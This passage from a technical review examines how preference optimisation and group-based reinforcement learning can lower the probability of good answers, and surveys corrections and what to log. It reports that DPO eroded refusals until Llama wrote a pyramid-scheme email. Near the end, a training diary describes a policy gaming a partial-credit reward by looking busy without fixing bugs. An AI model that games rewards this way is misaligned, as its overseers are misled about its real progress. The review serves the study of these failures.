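Razin and colleagues then studied a case where displacement changes which requests a model refuses. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. The training set used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

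For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO pushed one refusal up and the other down, much as it had with No and Never. After one pass through the data, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Refusals fell similarly on held-out prompts. When asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, for instance, Llama gave two nearly identical refusals before training but wrote the email afterwards.

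Some of the pairs consisted of two harmful answers, so training on them directly rewarded compliance. But refusals also dropped when training used only pairs of refusals, so the pairs of harmful answers can't be the whole cause. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their one-token runs, which may have enlarged the effect. They don't claim that displacement generally has such consequences, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many tasks.

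### Correct answers that barely gain under GRPO

Group-based reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of answers that resemble good ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* calls the result lazy likelihood displacement, a term that covers correct answers whose probability rises very little or falls. The experiments used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and eight answers per mathematics question, and kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, the researchers reset the model, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

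With DeepSeek-1.5B, the correct answers to a significant share of the questions became less likely. With the two Qwen models, many correct answers barely gained probability. Removing the downward pushes increased the gains, several-fold for many questions, but reduced them for some questions on Qwen-Math-1.5B.

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were almost right, or right but in the wrong format. One question asked how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly and explained the method, then missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO lowers the probability of those correct steps along with that of the mistake. A score similar to CHES identified five of the ten worst-affected questions for DeepSeek and six of ten for Qwen-Math, compared with about two expected by chance.

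Ren describes the same effect as forces between tokens and traces the harm to particular tokens in the wrong answers. Removing all the wrong answers from training would go too far. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when trained only to raise the probability of correct answers, compared with 41.1 per cent under GRPO, although one AIME problem accounts for half of that gap.

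#### The baseline's part in a group

GRPO's baseline determines the relative weight of pushing correct answers up and wrong answers down. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, each wrong answer has $p/(1-p)$ times the weight of a correct one, which is three times at a success rate of 75 per cent. For an isolated pair, the threshold for the inner product would then be one third, but in a group, correct answers also raise each other's probability.

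Suppose two of eight answers are correct, every gradient has a squared length of 1, and any two gradients have an inner product of 0.3. With the group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, the log-probability of each correct answer changes by $0.75 \times 1.3 - 6 \times 0.25 \times 0.3 = +0.525$. With a baseline of 0.5, such as a batch average that includes easier prompts, it changes by $0.5 \times 1.3 - 6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.25$.

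Fresh sampling limits how general this kind of interference can be. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged rests on the fact that the gradient directions of a policy's own answers average to zero. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the average directions of all correct and all wrong answers to a prompt, then

$$p\,S^+ + (1-p)\,S^- = 0$$

so the two averages point in opposite directions, and pushing wrong answers down helps the correct ones on average. In a very large group, a small step therefore can't lower the average log-probability of the correct answers. The drops in groups of eight must come from the particular answers sampled or from steps too large for the approximation. For example, if all eight answers happen to open with the same common phrase, the right and wrong ones share a direction that rarer openings would have cancelled in a larger sample. Stored pairs offer no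 such protection.

### When the decline feeds itself

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a much more destructive form of this problem in models that answer questions using a search engine. They used GRPO to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters. They sampled five answers per prompt and based the reward only on the outcome. In all four models, training collapsed within 300 steps and the reward fell to zero.

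Their detailed example went through three phases. At first, the log-probability of correct answers stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, it declined slowly while the reward kept rising. Then the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradient grew rapidly and training broke down.

Deng and colleagues explain the acceleration as a "death spiral":

1. Pushing down wrong answers also lowers correct answers that resemble them.
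2. The policy becomes less confident in what it writes, and unlikely tokens have longer gradients.
3. The next downward pushes therefore move the shared parameters further, and the correct answers lose more.

The slow decline alone is weak evidence for this account, because the average log-probability of correct answers also falls when a policy learns more ways to be correct, and the reward was still rising. A second test is more informative because it follows fixed answers. Deng and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model at various points in training, sampled eight answers to each of 50 questions, kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers, and made one GRPO update per question. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct answers to more than half of these questions lost probability.

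The model's entropy also rose sharply before the collapse, while answer length and the frequency of valid searches hardly changed. This rise in entropy is the opposite of the squeezing effect, which makes a policy more certain.

When a model uses search, its right and wrong answers start out unusually similar. By step 140, the first search in about 60 per cent of wrong answers returned the same documents as the first search in a correct answer. The first search query lost probability faster than the text after it, and eventually the model began writing nonsense in the query. Search results also add text that the model didn't write, and each additional round of searching made the model's next words less likely.

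Searches shared by correct and wrong answers can explain stalled probability more easily than falling probability. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and all three open with the same good query, which three of the five wrong answers also use. With the group mean as baseline, the query's net weight is $3 \times 0.625 - 3 \times 0.375 = +0.75$. GRPO still reinforces the query, though less than half as strongly as if no wrong answer had used it. For the query to lose probability, something else has to contribute, such as spillover from differently worded queries or the large gradients of unlikely answers.

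Other researchers have blamed such collapses on a mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training, or on low-probability wrong answers that produce extreme importance ratios. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why PPO remains comparatively stable on similar tasks, or why the reward starts to fall before the final breakdown. PPO's value network may contribute to its stability, because a baseline that rises after a good search keeps a later mistake from counting against that search. Li and colleagues' Optimal Token Baseline also kept tool-using models stable by changing only the baseline, although they attributed the stability to lower noise.

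The best evidence that falling probabilities cause the collapse comes from penalizing them. The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed around step 200 without a penalty and around step 220 with a weak one. With a penalty 20 times as strong, it was still stable at step 500. But such a penalty also restrains the policy in general, so the test can't rule out the other explanations.

### When is the loss harmless?

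Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Sometimes the preferred answer should lose probability. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy makes any answer with a reward below $\beta\log Z(x)$ less likely than it was under the reference model, even if it is the better one in its pair.

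Equally good answers can gain probability when the preferred answer loses it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) took one DPO step on a single pair and found that paraphrases of the preferred answer also became more likely, while unrelated answers barely changed. So over a whole dataset, probability could move from the preferred wording to similar ones without a user noticing the difference.

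The refusal experiments show that the preferred answer's own probability can reveal very little. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three variants. One added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, one used human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, and one used only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers were least similar, as measured by a length-corrected version of CHES.

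| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |

Training on the least similar pairs lowered the probability of the preferred refusals by tens of log-points, yet the models refused more often. They also refused more often than the models trained with the supervised loss, whose preferred refusals had gained probability. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals.

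A better test is therefore to sample new answers before and after training and sort them by what they do. Suppose a policy has 40 ways of refusing a request, each with a probability of 2 per cent, totalling 80 per cent. If training halves the probability of the stored refusal, its log-probability falls by 0.69 whether the total rises to 85 per cent or drops to 50, so we need the total to tell whether the policy has become less safe. A checker can sort answers to mathematics problems. Sorting open-ended writing is much harder because good answers have no clear boundary, and Razin and colleagues leave open where the probability goes in such cases.

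The spread of the policy's probabilities is a warning sign that takes fewer resources to monitor. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making preferred answers more likely didn't necessarily improve performance, and that somewhat lower probabilities tended to make outputs more diverse. But when the entropy over the most likely tokens stopped rising and began to fall, training had usually gone too far. In the search agents, the warning was a sudden rise in entropy, so a sharp change in either direction is a reason to inspect new samples.

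A drop in the preferred answer's probability is more worrying when developers want the model to reproduce that answer. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of human-written solutions and answers copied from a stronger model. When the preferred answer is only the better of two mediocre attempts, the drop may be an improvement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair of similar answers may still hold useful information about what makes one better, even if DPO's loss extracts it poorly.

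## Which corrections limit the damage from negative examples, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to stop negative examples from harming good answers is to train only on preferred or correct answers. This gives a worse model in most comparisons, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the negative examples and limit the harm.

### Why keep negative examples?

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared losses that make rejected answers less likely with losses that only make preferred answers more likely, on the same stored data. Making rejected answers less likely helped most when the reference model rarely wrote the best answers. In one artificial task, shorter answers earned more reward, but the reference model seldom wrote very short ones. DPO got much closer to the best length than supervised training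 on the preferred answers did. When the reward was highest at lengths the reference model already produced often, the two methods did about equally well.

A further test on small bandit problems isolated the effect of making bad answers less likely. Best-of-N, a supervised method that trains on the highest-scoring of several answers, did clearly worse than IPO. Adding a term that made bad answers less likely raised its performance to IPO's level.

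The freed probability didn't always go to the preferred answers. In the bandit problems, preferred answers gained probability when there were few prompts, but lost it to answers outside the dataset when there were many. DPO also lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following comparisons. Even so, DPO raised the average reward more than supervised training did. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers gained probability. Tajwar and colleagues suggest this happened because UltraFeedback often pairs answers from models of different ability, making them less alike. The model was also larger, which may have contributed.

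### Training on failures alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* tested the most extreme case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and training discarded the correct answers and made the wrong ones less likely. The paper's table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

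| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Upward pushes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Downward pushes only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Downward pushes, upward ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Learning only from failures nearly matched GRPO at one attempt and kept the original model's variety. (On AIME, the gain over the original model at 256 attempts is only two problems.)

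The result is less surprising because discarding the correct answers is equivalent to choosing a baseline, as explained earlier. With rewards of +1 and −1, that baseline is 1, and the last row corresponds to a baseline of about 0.82. In both cases, the average update on fresh samples still points along the true gradient if we ignore clipping and length weighting.

The samples were fresh enough for this to hold approximately. The trainer made about four updates per batch before generating new answers, and clipping stopped lowering a token's probability once it had fallen by 20 per cent. When the policy stopped making a mistake, that mistake disappeared from the training data. In contrast, the Llama runs that collapsed with the baseline at the group mean refreshed their samples only every 250 steps and had no clipping. DPO normally never refreshes its pairs.

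The runs were also short. Performance declined noticeably when training on failures alone continued for hundreds of gradient steps, but not in the version with small upward pushes. One likely reason is noise. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a group-mean baseline gives them no weight, but a baseline of 1 pushes all eight down. These pushes cancel only on average over many samples, and a run can drift far before they do.

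*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings that gave extra weight to downward pushes. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that such a method is safe.

The effect of training on wrong answers also depends on the model's starting ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) trained models for 300 steps on only correct or only wrong answers. Wrong answers alone worked well where the model was already strong, but correct answers alone worked better on logic puzzles where it was weak. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, which doesn't help much if the right step isn't among them. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that either kind of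 one-sided training harmed reasoning, and that the harm grew as training continued.

Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write wrong solutions with coherent reasoning. Using these as negative examples beat every alternative tested on three models, while cruder negative examples often did worse than the reinforcement learning baseline. But plausible wrong answers are the most likely to cause likelihood displacement, because they share the most with correct ones.

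### Weakening the push on rejected answers

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplied the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$, usually slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y^+) - f\,\beta\,h(y^-)\big)$$

At the first step, the two answers have weights in the ratio 1 to $-f$. A policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of $f/(1+f)$ gives the same ratio. Reducing $f$ from 1 to 0.75 is therefore like lowering the baseline from 0.5 to 0.43. In the previous section's example, where the gradients had squared lengths of 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, DPO changed the two log-probabilities by −0.2 and −0.8. With $f = 0.75$, they change by +0.1 and −0.3. The preferred answer now gains probability, but the margin grows by 0.4 instead of 0.6.

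Yang, Jiang and colleagues proved that this trade-off depends on the same inner product. For Llama 3 8B before preference training, a factor below 1 would help the preferred answer in 71 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs and slow the margin's growth in 82 per cent.

The factor $f$ also makes the loss change when both answers become less likely. If both log-ratios drop by 100 and $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside the sigmoid stays the same under DPO. With $f = 0.95$, it drops by 0.5, so the loss rises. With $f = 1.05$, it rises by 0.5, so training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely. When the team tried 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

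Making the preferred answers more probable didn't reliably improve the models' own answers. A factor of 0.95 reduced perplexity on the preferred answers from 19.0 to 4.5, so the typical probability per token rose from about 1/19 to 1/4.5. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.44 with this factor and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Llama did best at 0.9, with 6.74. No constant factor beat DPO on Qwen, though raising the factor gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. At 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO.

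#### A separate factor for each answer

*Gradient-Gated DPO* replaces the constant factor with a gate that closes as the rejected answer becomes unlikely:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. The gate is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$ and 0.5 at $s = 0.1$, and it approaches 0.007 as $s$ approaches zero. The trainer recalculates the gate throughout training but treats it as a constant when computing each gradient.

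The gate helps mostly by keeping the upward push on the preferred answer strong. Suppose the preferred answer has a log-ratio of −10, the rejected one has −40, and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.05 each, in units of $\beta$, because the margin is already 3. With $g = 0.1$, the gated margin is −0.6, so the upward weight is 0.65 and the downward weight is 0.06. The downward push is no weaker than under DPO, but the upward push is about fourteen times as strong.

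The table shows changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gating reduced the margin by about 40 per cent and almost eliminated the damage to other answers. But Cal-DPO provided most of that benefit without a gate. DPO-Shift barely helped here, although a smaller factor might have helped more.

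Preferred answers gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but with LLaMA-7B their probability fell little or not at all even without the correction. The evidence that answers improved is weak, because the win rates of 52 to 69 per cent come from only 30 prompts. The threshold also needs tuning. In a version with extra supervised training and a threshold of 0.03, the gate barely activated on Pythia, and the preferred answers lost 5.4 log-points.

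### Sparing the tokens that both answers need

A rejected solution may contain correct arithmetic before its mistake, and DPO pushes all of it down. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead give every rejected token its own weight. They compute the token's gradient and take its inner product with two others: the gradient of the preferred answer in the same pair, and the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger inner product is the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

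$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Tokens whose gradients align with preferred behaviour get smaller weights. But the formula limits all weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so it weakens even the downward pushes that cause no interference. Some of the benefit could have come from this weaker push overall. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this with random or uniform weights that had the same average, and both did worse.

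After training on 209,000 pairs, OLMo 3 7B averaged 41.0 over eleven benchmarks with DPO and 42.0 with GAW-PO, up from 39.9 before preference training. Most of GAW-PO's gain over DPO came from reasoning and coding. It scored 49.8 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 45.5 for DPO, and 24.8 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 21.4. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below both DPO (33.3) and the original model (31.5).

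A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model, and GAW-PO's advantage over DPO was much larger in that setting. DPO did best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, which was also higher than DPO's best.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them. The weights reflect the model before preference training, so they may become less accurate as the policy changes.

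### Changing the optimizer

Luo and colleagues leave the loss and the data alone. Their practical version of sharpness-aware minimization, logits-SAM, displaces only the output layer's weights $W$ before computing each gradient, in the direction that increases the DPO loss:

$$W' = W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\|}$$

At the displaced point, the preferred answer is usually slightly less likely and the rejected one slightly more likely. The push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the upward push on the preferred answer becomes a little stronger and the downward push on the rejected answer a little weaker.

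Logits-SAM adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time because its displacement affects only the last layer. With Pythia-2.8B, it raised DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 56.4 to 60.5 per cent on dialogues and from 34.8 to 36.6 per cent on summaries. In a version of the refusal experiment described earlier, Gemma refused 72.3 per cent of held-out unsafe requests before training, 70.8 per cent after DPO and 75.4 per cent after DPO with logits-SAM. Removing the half of the pairs with the most similar answers instead raised the rate to 78.5 per cent, and using both corrections raised it to 87.7 per cent.

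The method adds a sensitive setting, the displacement $\rho$. The best value for Pythia was $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-3}$, the win rate on summaries fell to 29.9 per cent, below that of ordinary DPO. The main results use the best of three values, which slightly favours the method.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Unlearning makes a trained model forget chosen text, so it often uses only negative examples. The obvious method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to lower the text's log-probability. *RIFT* (2026) proves that the resulting loss has no lower limit, so training never stops pushing the log-probability down, as with stored wrong answers under plain REINFORCE.

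Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, keeps only the rejected half of a DPO-like loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h(y)\big)$$

This is BCO's loss for a bad answer with the shift $\delta$ set to zero, multiplied by a constant. It can't fall below zero. The downward push has weight $2\sigma(\beta h)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

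Suppose each training step lowers the text's log-probability by the weight on its gradient. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000, while NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has lowered it by about 53. The next 1,000 NPO steps lower it by only 7 more. NPO's developers reported usable results for forgetting half of a dataset of invented author biographies, while earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

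NPO makes the model forget unwanted text more slowly, and its push against that text starts to weaken late. With $\beta = 0.1$, text that has become ten times less likely still gets 89 per cent of the original push, compared with 10 per cent under TOPR. NPO also doesn't control which outputs gain the lost probability, so developers often combine it with ordinary training on text the model should keep.

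### What to log

Tracking only the margin can miss serious damage, as it did in DPO training of Pythia-410M. It therefore helps to track the log-probabilities of preferred, rejected and unrelated answers separately on a fixed held-out set. If all three fall, the next step is to sample new answers to see what the model now writes.

The net weight for each prompt should include everything that affects the final update. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, a group-mean baseline makes the upward and downward pushes cancel. If clipping then removes one of the two upward pushes of +0.75, the net weight becomes −0.75. A persistently negative net weight is most dangerous when the samples are stale or stored. The log should also include the share of groups in which every advantage is zero, because those groups have a net weight of zero but the model learns nothing from them.

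Trainers often cap the gradient norm, so they should record it before applying the cap. A sudden rise in the norm may still come too late to serve as a warning. In Deng and colleagues' search agents, the log-probability of correct answers had been falling for about 60 steps before the gradient norm surged.

Entropy is easier to interpret alongside answer length and the share of outputs that are truncated or that the checker can't parse. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes earlier research that attributed collapse in agents to answers that follow the same template regardless of the question. Comparing answers to different prompts can reveal the template even when each answer is well formed.

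### Six runs from a training diary

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes repeated attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. The first run used plain GRPO and rewarded the model only if the tests passed. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and answers shrank to about four tokens, but the job kept running without an error.

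| Run | Main changes | Result | Did the baseline play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | Entropy collapsed | Yes: most groups had only failures, so all their advantages were zero |
| 2 | KL penalty and limits on entropy-reducing updates | Survived, with oscillating entropy | No |
| 3 | Stronger limits, different learning rate | Entropy stable, reward falling | Indirectly: length weighting can unbalance pushes that the group mean balances |
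| 4 | New averaging over tokens, partial credit | First stable reward, then overfitting | Yes: partial credit gave answers in a group different rewards |
| 5 | More problems, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 | No: Verma blames the learning rate |
| 6 | Falling learning rate, stronger limits and KL penalty | Stable for 146 steps, no new ability | No: too few successes and a misleading reward |

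Verma attributes the first collapse to the model switching to short, safe outputs because it couldn't solve the task. But groups of identical failures produce no update under GRPO, and this run had no KL penalty or entropy term, so the updates that caused the collapse must have come mainly from the few groups with mixed results. Logging those groups separately would have shown which answers were gaining probability.

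Verma recommends changing one thing at a time, though most of these runs changed several. The second run added both a KL penalty and limits on individual updates, so we can't tell which one kept it from failing.

The partial credit in the later runs rewarded activity such as running commands and editing files. This made rewards within a group differ from the group mean, but the policy learned to be active without fixing more bugs. By the end of the sixth run, its average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181, and only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test.
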